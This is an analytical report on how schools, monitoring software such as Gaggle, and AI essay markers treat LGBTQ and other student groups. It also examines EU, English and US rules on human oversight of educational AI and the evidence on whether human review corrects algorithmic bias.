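Researchers know less about how schools treat lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) students than about how schools treat students of different races or genders. Most of the evidence on human bias concerns punishment, and those findings conflict.

### Punishment and marks

The National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health followed a representative sample of Americans in grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95. Students who were attracted to their own sex, or who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, faced a higher risk of expulsion, arrest and conviction. Those who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual had 53 per cent higher odds of being stopped by police. These differences remained after researchers accounted for students' behaviour, including illegal conduct. Girls in these groups were at particularly high risk.

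The sociologist Joel Mittleman found a similar pattern in a later generation, according to Princeton University's *Lesbian and bisexual girls at greater risk for school discipline* (2018). In a survey of about 3,400 teenagers born in American cities between 1998 and 2000, girls attracted to girls had 95 per cent higher odds of suspension or expulsion than other girls, while boys attracted to boys had no apparent extra risk. If a school suspended 10 per cent of other girls, those odds would mean suspending about 18 per cent of girls attracted to girls. Behaviour problems reported by parents explained only 38 per cent of the difference. Bias and conduct at school that parents never saw may each explain some of the rest.

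A more recent national survey found no overall gap. Krause, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Report of Unfair Discipline at School and Associations with Health Risk Behaviors*, analysed answers from 20,103 high-school students in 2023. In the previous year, 18.5 per cent of LGBTQ+ students and 18.9 per cent of heterosexual students felt that their school had disciplined them unfairly. Among multiracial students, the figures were 32.6 and 16.7 per cent. The survey asked only about punishments that students considered unfair, so it doesn't contradict Mittleman. It also combined boys and girls when comparing students by sexuality. Girls reported less unfair discipline than boys (16.4 against 21.6 per cent), so if the LGBTQ+ group had a larger share of girls, similar overall rates could hide higher rates among LGBTQ+ students than among heterosexual students of the same sex.

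Surveys that cover only LGBTQ students can show how common a bad experience is among these students, but not whether it is more common than among their classmates. This limit applies to Glisten's *School Experiences of LGBTQ+ Youth in the U.S* (2026), which draws on 2,800 students, and to a Human Rights Campaign survey (2023) of nearly 13,000.

There is even less evidence on marking. Mittleman (2022) found that academic outcomes differ by sexuality, and that these differences vary sharply by sex, but such disparities don't show that teachers mark equal work differently. Marking experiments have mostly looked for other biases. In *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status* (Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues, 2024), 1,717 trainee teachers in Spain graded essays and favoured girls and students with highbrow cultural tastes. To test for bias by sexuality, a similar experiment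 could have a boy mention his girlfriend in one copy of an essay and his boyfriend in the other.

### From a student's diary to an alert

Algorithms affect LGBTQ students most directly through software that monitors what students write and search for online. In a 2022 survey, 89 per cent of American teachers said their district used such software (Education Week, 2022). Education Week (2023) reported that 40 per cent of teachers said their school monitored students' personal devices, for example when students logged in to a school account.

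Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, describe how Gaggle, one of the main products, works. Gaggle covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. Suppose a sixteen-year-old called Sam writes in an online diary, on a school laptop at 11pm, that he is gay, that his parents would throw him out if they knew, and that he sometimes wants to disappear. Gaggle's algorithm detects a possible sign of self-harm and sends a screenshot to a company employee. If the employee thinks it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. In an emergency it phones school officials, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to check on Sam. A school counsellor reads the alert and decides whether to call his parents.

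At least two adults have now read that Sam is gay, and his parents may find out next. Revealing someone's sexuality or gender identity without their consent is called outing.

This is human oversight, since people check the algorithm's output before anyone acts on it. Mr Hale can undo a wrong mark by correcting it before Amira sees it, but a reviewer who dismisses a false alarm about Sam has still read his diary. Better reviewers would reduce unnecessary calls to parents, but they would have to read just as many private messages.

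### What released records and surveys show

Bryan and Lurye were able to examine real alerts because school district officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents after the two requested information about the district's monitoring. The files had no password protection. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but says links to the files must stay open until then so that staff can respond quickly at night.

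The software marked over 1,000 documents as possible signs of suicide risk and almost 800 as possible threats of violence. Between October 2023 and October 2024, it produced alerts about nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of the district's enrolment. Many were false alarms, including one about an essay on the importance of consent. The alerts may have outed at least six students to staff, because these students had written that they were gay or transgender or that their gender distressed them. The number could be higher if other alerts revealed a student's identity less obviously, or lower if staff already knew.

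In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, even though most staff surveyed had found it helpful.

National surveys suggest that such cases are not isolated, but the surveys are a poor guide to how many students have been outed. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, 13 per cent of students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. A later CDT brief puts the figure among LGBTQ+ students at 29 per cent. Several students can report the same outing, so in a school of 1,000, a single case that 130 students heard about could produce the 13 per cent figure. The student survey covered about 860 high-schoolers, according to Government Technology. If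 a fifth of them were LGBTQ+, the 29 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

The brief also reports that LGBTQ+ students were more likely than their peers to face discipline or police contact because of monitoring. According to Education Week's 2022 article, 78 per cent of teachers at schools with monitoring said the software had identified students for discipline, and 54 per cent said it had connected students with a counsellor or similar help. If teachers or principals already punish some LGBTQ students more harshly, more alerts will give them more opportunities to do so.

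Fifty-five per cent of LGBTQ+ students were comfortable with a counsellor seeing monitoring data, compared with 71 per cent of other students. Seventy per cent said that nobody should receive information from monitoring that reveals a student's sexuality or gender identity.

Monitoring may now reach conversations that students would once have had with a friend. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, 42 per cent of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in 2024–25. Nearly a third of students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so through a device or program that their school provided. The Vancouver files included excerpts from role-play with chatbots.

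### Removing "gay" from the list

Earlier versions of the software flagged words about sexuality directly. *Minneapolis Schools’ ‘Gaggle’ Software On Kids’ Devices Reports ‘Gay’, ‘LGBTQ’ Users* (Bell, 2021) summarises an analysis of public records by The 74, an education news site, which found that Gaggle was reporting students' use of such words in Minneapolis. The district announced in June 2022 that it would stop using the software, according to *Minneapolis Schools To End Controversial Online Surveillance Tool* (YR Media, 2022). That September the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, said it would return a $25,000 donation from Gaggle. *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company* (Keierleber, 2022) reports that the charity acknowledged concerns about the tool's effect on LGBTQ students.

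Downes reports in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* that Gaggle has since stopped flagging "gay" and "lesbian", citing greater acceptance of queer students in schools. The American digital-rights group EFF says that GoGuardian, another large monitoring company, told the group it had also removed LGBTQ terms.

The change removes a clear bias. Suppose two boys tell friends about a first date, one with a girl and one with a boy, and the software flags only the second message because it contains "gay". The boys did the same thing, and the flagged word is a proxy for sexual orientation. Anyone with access to the word list can find and fix this problem for every school at once, which is much easier than finding each teacher who reacts badly to the same message.

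Sam's diary would still trigger an alert, because it suggests self-harm. An algorithm can treat everyone's distress alike and still flag LGBTQ students more often. Johns, Lowry and colleagues (2020) report in *Trends in Violence Victimization and Suicide Risk by Sexual Identity* that lesbian, gay and bisexual students face a higher risk of suicide than heterosexual students. Suppose 20 per cent of a district's 1,000 LGBTQ students write about serious distress, compared with 10 per cent of its 9,000 other students, and the software catches half of these messages in each group. It will flag 10 per cent of LGBTQ students and 5 per cent of the others, even though the flagging isn't biased. But if a quarter of the flagged messages from LGBTQ students also mention their sexuality or gender identity, the alerts could out 25 students, a harm the others don't face.

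Schools could reduce that harm and still act on the warning. The alert could say that Sam may be at risk and leave out the rest of the diary entry, and the counsellor could talk to him before calling his parents. But the company's reviewer could still read the entry, and a counsellor who fears that a student is in immediate danger may not have time to ask what his parents know.

### Do the alerts prevent suicides?

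The companies' best argument is that the students most at risk of being outed may also be the ones most in need of help. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm. In another district, a student who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to reach staff, knowing they would read the messages. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, compares unmonitored computers to a playground without fences or supervision.

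These accounts make it plausible that some alerts have saved lives, but nobody has measured how many. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring lowers suicide rates or violence. They cite a 2023 review by RAND, an American research organisation, which found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. School officials told them the software had, they believed, saved lives, but the officials did not track its effectiveness.

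Suicide is rare, so a convincing study would have to be very large. If 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year and monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, a one-year trial would need about 3.5 million students with monitoring and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Differences between districts would raise that number. But Gaggle alone covers about 6 million students, so researchers could plausibly do such a study over several years if districts adopted the software at randomly chosen times.

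The study should also compare monitoring with other uses of the money. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND review, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

Monitoring can also discourage students from looking for help. When Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A student with questions about their sexuality might do the same, and alerts alone would not show how many students had stopped searching. Adults may also fail to act on what they know. Owasso had used Gaggle since 2016, but a federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports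 of sexual harassment, mainly homophobic bullying. The investigation followed the 2024 suicide of Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student whom classmates had bullied.

### AI scores with and without a stated identity

Language models could treat LGBTQ students differently when marking their work if teachers or school records reveal a student's identity. *Feedback or Filtering?*, a study presented at a conference in March 2026, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2 on 652 short texts from a trial of a mental health programme for adolescents. Each model gave every text a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation, first without information about the writer and then with the writer's race, gender identity and sexual orientation. These details also included an invented religion and social class, because the trial had not recorded them.

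Scores were higher overall when the models received the writer's identity. Gemini's scores changed most, with an effect size of 1.01, or roughly one standard deviation. When the models had an identity, their explanations focused less on emotional insight and more on grammar, structure and clarity. One queer, transgender student's score rose, and the feedback praised an informal tone as authentic. The score did not rise for a student with a similar gender identity and sexuality who was two years younger and labelled Jewish.

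The researchers added several labels at once and reported no separate effect for sexual orientation, so these results don't show that the models favour LGBTQ students. An audit that changed only the writer's stated sexuality would test this directly.

A companion study, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, gives results by group. It used longer texts by the same 652 adolescents, with all of a student's answers joined together, and had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score them in May 2025. Stating the writers' identities had these effects when the models had no rubric:

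| Group | Average rise in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| LGBQ+ | 1.65 |
| Transgender and gender-diverse | 2.16 |
| White | 1.73 |
| Hispanic | 1.75 |
| Mixed-race | 2.16 |

The researchers suggest that newer models may inflate marginalised students' scores to seem fair. The figures only weakly support this. White students gained about as much as LGBQ+ students, while Black and Asian students' scores did not change significantly. The groups also overlap heavily, because 79 per cent of the sample was LGBQ+. Evidence of favouritism would require a larger rise for LGBQ+ students than for heterosexual students, but the study does not report the rise for heterosexual students. The estimated rise for all students together, from a different statistical model, was 2.2 points, so there is no sign that LGBQ+ students gained more than others.

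Stating the writer's identity still raised scores by roughly 3 points when the models had a rubric, whereas in Quinn's experiment a rubric nearly closed the racial gap in teachers' ratings. The rubric lowered scores by about 3 points when the models were not given an identity, so scores with both were close to scores with neither. The two models' assessments of the texts also agreed less when they were given both. The researchers recommend using a rubric without demographic information, which is sensible whether or not the extra points amount to favouritism.

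### Auditing a characteristic that schools don't record

Researchers can rarely compare real marks directly by students' sexuality. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a public set of about 24,000 American essays for testing marking programs. The details it lists about the writers include race, English-learner status, economic disadvantage and gender, but not sexuality. Schools seldom have that information either. Mittleman said in 2018 that laws in seven states against discussing LGBTQ issues in schools had made it hard for researchers to collect this information from students.

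An audit with invented texts avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require knowing any real student's sexuality. A company could send its monitoring software 1,000 pairs of messages that differ only in whether a boy mentions a girlfriend or a boyfriend, and count the alerts for each version. A school could test a marking model in the same way. But the audit would not show how often real LGBTQ students trigger alerts, or what teachers and parents do afterwards.

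Measuring those outcomes requires knowing who is LGBTQ, and school forms that ask students would produce poor data. Suppose 100 of a school's 1,000 students are LGBTQ but only 40 say so. If alerts affect 12 per cent of those 40, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish their rate from a rate of 6 per cent among classmates. The 40 may also be unrepresentative, since students who feel safe enough to answer may have more supportive teachers and families.

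Even a complete record would miss part of a teacher's bias, because that bias depends on what the teacher knows or guesses about a student, and the guess may be wrong. A heterosexual boy whom a teacher assumes to be gay may face the same bias as a gay student, but he would be in the comparison group in the school's data, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The record would also be dangerous because a hacker or careless official could expose a list of LGBTQ students, and parents might ask to see their child's file. The Vancouver release shows that this risk is real even for data a district collects to protect students. Monitoring creates some of the same danger without making an audit possible, because the alerts reveal some students' sexuality but contain no information about students the software did not flag.

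An anonymous survey like the one Krause and colleagues used is safer, but it relies on students' own accounts of how their school treated them. Where the law allows it, outside researchers could ask students about their sexuality, link the answers to marks and alerts using codes instead of names, and give schools only the totals. They would have to combine data from many schools, because if a report said monitoring had flagged two of the three gay students in a year group, classmates might work out who they were.

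## Laws and rules that require a human to oversee educational AI

Schools in the European Union will soon have to assign a person to oversee some of the AI they use. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, four of which are in education. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that July and moved the date for the education uses to 2 December 2027. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, explains the change in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

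### Which educational uses are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples for each of the four uses:

| High-risk use | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admissions or assigning students to schools and courses | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that answers questions about admission |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool that only gives students feedback |
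| Assessing the right level of education for a student | Software that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Software that studies national trends in attainment |
| Detecting forbidden behaviour during tests | Software that watches for cheating in online exams | Plagiarism checks on homework |

Under the draft, software that only gives feedback is not high-risk. The rules would therefore usually not cover the comments in *Marked Pedagogies* that changed with a student's stated race, unless the teacher also used the software's reports to decide grades. Courts could read the law more broadly, because the second use applies "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", according to the text that Media & Learning (2026) reproduces. A program that chooses a student's next exercise arguably does that.

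The list includes software that places students in special education programmes, but not behaviour plans. The draft also leaves out software that watches for bullying in corridors and canteens, because that software doesn't monitor tests. By the same reasoning, the oversight rules probably wouldn't cover a program that flagged Sam's diary.

Some tools for checking teachers are exempt. One example is a program that detects when a teacher who usually gives high marks for an assignment suddenly gives a group of students low marks for the same work. It is exempt if it only looks for such patterns and a person investigates what it flags. The software that gave Amira's essay a 15 is a harder case, because it checks the teacher by giving the essay its own mark. Under the draft, systems that profile individual students are always high-risk.

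### What oversight means in Article 14

Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system
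- stop the system.

The article includes no way to measure whether oversight is effective, so a company might comply by warning teachers about automation bias and giving them an edit button, without showing that teachers correct wrong marks. Such a warning may do little for teachers who already distrust AI, as most of the Greek teachers did.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whereas one teacher can approve a mark.

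### One school with an AI marker

Suppose Amira's school is in Ireland, and in 2028 it buys a program that proposes marks for essays. The marks count towards students' grades for the year, so the program is high-risk.

The company must check the data it used to train and test the program for bias, and take steps to correct any it finds (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). If the teachers whose marks it used had favoured girls, the company should notice at this stage. It must also build oversight measures into the program or tell the school which ones to arrange. The company could hide the program's mark until the teacher has entered one, but Article 14 does not require this.

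Under Article 26, the school must follow the company's instructions and choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Mr Hale has 120 essays to check on a Sunday evening and his head of department expects him to accept the program's marks, the school has arguably given him neither support nor authority. The school must also ensure that any data it controls are relevant to the task, which is a good reason to remove names and ethnicity from the files. It must keep the program's logs for at least six months and tell students that AI helps to decide their marks.

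A school that is a public body must assess the program's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers, among other things, who will be affected, the risks to them, the oversight arrangements and what the school will do if something goes wrong. The Omnibus kept this duty, but EDRi worries that organisations will reuse so much of their data protection assessments that they consider only data protection risks.

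The Act gives Mr Hale no separate duties. The school sets his role and should ask him to read each essay, decide whether the proposed mark is right and change it if it isn't. He should also report anything odd. If the school has reason to think that the program puts students' rights at risk, it must suspend use of the program and tell the company and the authorities.

A school can avoid having to suspend the program by not looking for problems. It must monitor the program as the company instructs, but Article 26 does not itself require the school to compare marks by gender or ethnicity. If a head of department makes that comparison and finds a one-mark penalty against some group, the school may have to stop using the program mid-year.

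### Using ethnicity or sexual orientation to look for bias

EU data protection law puts extra limits on the use of certain kinds of data, including data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of these categories, so a school can compare girls' and boys' marks under the ordinary rules.

The original AI Act let companies use such sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, this exception covered organisations that develop AI or have it developed for them, so it did not help a school that had merely bought a program. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which also covers users. A school may now use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. It must also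 meet six conditions:

- Other data, including invented or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The school limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as codes instead of names.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the school documents their access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The school deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
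- The school records why it needed the data.

The first condition favours audits that use invented students. But such audits can miss a gap like the one in the ETS study, which the researchers found only because they knew real students' ethnicity. A school could reasonably argue that no other data would reveal such a gap.

The ban on sharing makes small schools' problems worse, because they can't pool their students' records to get a large enough sample. They could probably still share their overall results without any student's record leaving a school. Suppose five schools each compare 50 minority students with 50 others, and find that the program takes an extra 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 points from the minority students. The average, 0.2, is about as precise as one comparison of 250 students with 250 others.

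In its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Disability Forum objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The Forum considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The six conditions reduce the danger, but a school can still leak a file it has promised to protect, as the Vancouver district did. The objection about duties also still applies to schools, because Article 4a allows them to look for bias but states that they don't have to.

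### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

In England, which is outside the EU, Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, so AI can't be the sole marker of work for a qualification Ofqual regulates, such as a GCSE. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* says the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking. The rule doesn't cover ordinary classwork like Amira's essay.

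Ofqual is concerned about appeals as well as bias. Students can challenge an exam mark and have someone review it. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) warns that this becomes harder if the AI's explanation for the mark is unreliable or missing.

The rule does not specify how much the human has to do. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) considers three ways to oversee an AI that marks first. People could mark every answer again, mark only some, or monitor the statistics for signs of trouble. Marking everything again would use up much of the time the AI saved, and Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is necessary. Williamson also says that agreement with human markers is not enough to show that AI marks are valid, and that the evidence must come from the particular qualification and its students, so good results in a maths exam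 would not justify using the same AI for English essays.

### American law after disparate impact

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It applies whether or not a school uses software to make decisions. It does not cover gender or sexual orientation.

Until 2026 the Education Department could enforce Title VI against both intentional racial discrimination and disparate impact. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Suppose a marking program never sees students' race but takes half a mark off essays with features of African American English, although the task doesn't require standard English. Investigators could have asked whether the penalty served an educational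 purpose and whether a fairer program would work as well.

An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules that December, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) did the same on 24 July 2026. According to K-12 Dive, the Education Department did not ask for public comment first, and 60 civil rights groups objected. Parents can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals have no right to do so (Education Week, 2026).

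The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rules allowed demographic data alone to prove a violation, and so pushed schools to consider race when they disciplined students. A difference in group averages is weak evidence of bias, but under the usual legal test it was only the first step in a case, because a school could then defend its policy by showing that it was necessary.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, so a district can't tell a program to mark Black students down. The law is less clear about a tool that writes stricter behaviour plans for students with Black names when nobody at the school knows about it or wants it. The tool treats students differently, but a complaint would have to show that the school intended to discriminate. The Daily Herald reports that the government has downsized and transferred the department's Office for Civil Rights, so there may also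 be fewer officials to investigate.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, which challenges the assumption behind rules like Article 14. He also argues that requiring oversight anyway makes faulty algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and the agencies and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm.

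A company could assure a head teacher that teachers will have the final say over the marks its program gives. The school could then buy the program, and a teacher might approve most marks in a few seconds. If a parent complained that the marks were biased, the company and the school could both point out that the teacher had approved them.

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Under Article 14, it is meant to deal with risks that remain after other requirements have been applied, including checks of the data for bias. Imperfect oversight also helps. The Greek teachers removed roughly half the error in an AI's harsh marks, and a student with a wrong mark is better off if somebody has the authority to change it.

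This reply shows that oversight can be worth having once a school uses an algorithm, but not that the school should have bought the algorithm. Suppose a program's marks have a bias of 0.3 points against one group, and teachers' reviews cut this to 0.16. If the bias was only 0.1 when teachers marked alone, marking is still less fair than it was before the school bought the program. The oversight rule reduced the harm if the school would have bought the program anyway, but contributed to it if the promise of oversight persuaded the school to buy.

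### Testing for bias before purchase

Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

A school could apply the same idea before it buys a marking program by measuring the bias in teachers' current marks, in the program's marks, and in the program's marks after teachers review them. In the example above, these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.16. The school should turn the program down because 0.16 is higher than the current 0.1, even though the company might advertise the fall from 0.3 to 0.16.

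The test must also include enough essays to rule out a serious bias. Suppose some schools will accept an extra penalty of at most 0.2 points on a six-point scale, and they measure a penalty of 0.05. If the difference between human and AI marks has a standard deviation of 0.8, a test with 250 essays from each group of students has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true penalty is unlikely to be above 0.19, just within the limit. With 50 essays from each group, the margin is 0.31 and the penalty could be as high as 0.36. Neither test would show a statistically significant bias, but only the larger one supports buying the program.

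The schools can do this without telling the company any student's ethnicity. They send it essays labelled with code numbers, receive the marks and make the comparison themselves. The contract should name the version of the model they tested and require a new test if the company changes the model.

Testing also takes time, which harms students if the program would be fairer than current marking. If the teachers' bias were 0.5 instead of 0.1, students would face that bias for every term of testing, when the reviewed program could have cut it to 0.16. Schools can save some of that time by running the program on essays teachers are already marking, without showing them its marks. To measure what teachers' reviews add, schools would still need some teachers to check the program's marks on essays that don't count towards anyone's grade.

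## When one corrects the other: the cases compared

Fixed procedures have narrowed several, but not all, of the gaps that people or tests produced in schools. There is much less evidence that teachers can narrow a gap that an algorithm produces.

| Case | Source of the bias or disparity | Intended corrector | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a boy's writing, US | Teachers who saw a name | Rubric | Racial gap fell from 4.7 to 0.6 points |
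| Gifted places, Florida | Referral by teachers and parents | Test for every child | White–Hispanic gap fell from 3.7 to 1.9 points; white–Black gap went from 4.7 to 4.9 |
| College English, New York | Placement test | Prediction from school grades and test scores | White–Black gap fell from about 17 to 8 points |
| College maths, New York | Placement test | Prediction from school grades and test scores | Hispanic students went from 2 points ahead of white students to 5 behind |
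| A levels, England 2020 | Teachers' grades | Ofqual's algorithm | White–Black gap at grade A or above was 7.8 points instead of 9.6 |
| Harsh "AI" marks, Greece | An invented AI error | Individual teachers | Teachers removed about half of the error; no comparison of groups |
| Behaviour plans, US | AI tools that received a name | Individual teachers | No measurement |
| Monitoring software, US | A word list that included "gay" | The software company | The company dropped the word; no count of alerts before and after |

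No school study has measured how much of an AI's bias against a group remains after a teacher's review. Part of the answer can be worked out with arithmetic, and there is some evidence from other professions.

### The gap in a combined mark

Suppose a school combines a teacher's mark and an AI's mark, and gives the AI's mark a weight w between 0 and 1. Let the gap be Group A's average mark minus Group B's for equally good work. Then:

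final gap = (1 − w) × teacher's gap + w × AI's gap.

If the teacher's gap is −0.4, the AI's is −0.1 and w is 0.5, the final gap is −0.25. That is fairer than the teacher alone but less fair than the AI alone. If the AI's gap is +0.2 instead, the final gap is −0.1, which is closer to zero than either the teacher's or the AI's. A weight of two-thirds on the AI would remove the gap.

A combined mark can therefore be fairer than both of its parts only if they are biased in opposite directions. When both disadvantage the same group, the fairest choice is to use the mark with the smaller gap. A school might still prefer the average, because averaging cancels some random error. If each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors are unrelated, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

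The best weight can also differ from group to group. Suppose the teacher's gap is −0.4 for Black students and −0.1 for students writing in a second language, while the AI's gaps are −0.1 and −0.5. Equal weights give gaps of −0.25 and −0.3, which narrows the teacher's gap for Black students but triples it for second-language writers.

### Uneven overriding

The formula uses the same weight for every student, but Mr Hale decides how far to follow the AI on each essay, and he may follow it further for some students than for others.

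If an even-handed AI marks 10 per cent of each group three points too low, and teachers fix 70 per cent of these errors for Group B but only 50 per cent for Group A, the teachers create an average gap of 0.06 points between the groups (0.1 × 3 × 0.2). That gap looks negligible across a year group, but among the students whose marks were wrong, those in Group A end up an average of 0.6 points worse off than those in Group B.

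Uneven overriding can also reduce bias. Suppose the AI makes the same error for 14 per cent of Group A and 10 per cent of Group B, which creates a bias of 0.12 points against Group A. If teachers fix 70 per cent of the errors for Group A and 50 per cent for Group B, Group A ends up 0.02 points ahead. A head of department who saw only that teachers overrode more marks in Group A could not tell whether they were favouring that group or correcting the AI's mistakes.

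### Why hiding group membership can fail

Schools can hide students' gender or ethnicity from an algorithm to stop it from using them. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show why this may not help if a biased person makes the final decision.

Suppose Mr Hale has to predict the marks, from 0 to 20, that students with a certain test score would get in an advanced writing class. Boys and girls with that score do equally well and average 12, but he expects 13 from the boys and 11 from the girls. An algorithm that ignores gender predicts an average of 12 for these students. His own predictions also average 12, so he has no reason to change them and still expects more from the boys.

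Now suppose the algorithm gives him the girls' average when he is considering a girl and the boys' average when he is considering a boy. Both are 12, and both contradict him. In the model that Gillis and her co-authors use, he combines each figure with his earlier belief, which leaves:

new gap = (σ² × believed gap + m × τ² × true gap) ÷ (σ² + m × τ²).

Here σ² is the variance of individual students' results, τ² measures how unsure he is about each group's average, and m is the number of past students of each gender in the data. If σ is 3, τ is 1 and m is 27, separate averages cut his gap from 2 marks to (9 × 2 + 27 × 0) ÷ (9 + 27), or 0.5.

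If the algorithm made the decision by itself, the advice would instead be to leave gender out, because a prediction that ignores gender treats boys and girls with the same score alike, while one that uses gender reproduces any difference in the data. Gillis and colleagues prove that including gender is fairer when the prediction goes to a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between groups, provided there is enough data and the decision-maker is willing to learn from it.

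They also report preliminary results from an experiment in which 1,241 people recruited online guessed how well others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with an average score for earlier test-takers. Some saw an average for men and women combined, and others saw an average for only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better than men, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Those who saw separate averages guessed that men and women had done about equally well.

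Simple prejudice does not explain this result. With combined averages, participants gave men and women of the same age and education similar scores on average, but they misjudged how age and education related to men's and women's scores. Separate averages widened the gap between guesses for men and women of the same age and education, in women's favour, and this made the guesses more accurate.

The problem is most serious for predictions, such as those behind placements, because a teacher can dismiss an average as not applying to this particular girl. An anonymous mark, such as the AI's 15 for Amira's essay, is harder to dismiss because it is evidence about her own work. If the AI's marks are fair, a teacher who gives them some weight will narrow the gap in his own marks in proportion to that weight. For placements, a school could leave gender out of each prediction and separately show teachers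 that last year's girls and boys with equal scores did equally well. This would give teachers the missing information, but the experiment did not test it.

### Child-protection workers and a risk score

The best field evidence on people who work with an algorithm comes from outside schools. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection workers decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, that predicts outcomes such as a child's removal from home.

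Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child who scored 15 or more. The rule would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children, while the workers' gap was 9 points. After the county supplied better data, the same team published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

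| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers kept most of the score's disparity out of their decisions, but their own disparity hardly changed. If they had averaged their judgement with the score, the final gap would have been between 7.8 and 17.9 points. The actual gap was slightly below 7.8, so they must have departed from the score more often in ways that narrowed the gap. In the original data, workers declined to investigate 22 per cent of all Black children despite a high score, compared with 18 per cent of white children.

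A smaller disparity is not necessarily fairer, because the groups may face different risks. The accuracy results also conflict. The score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

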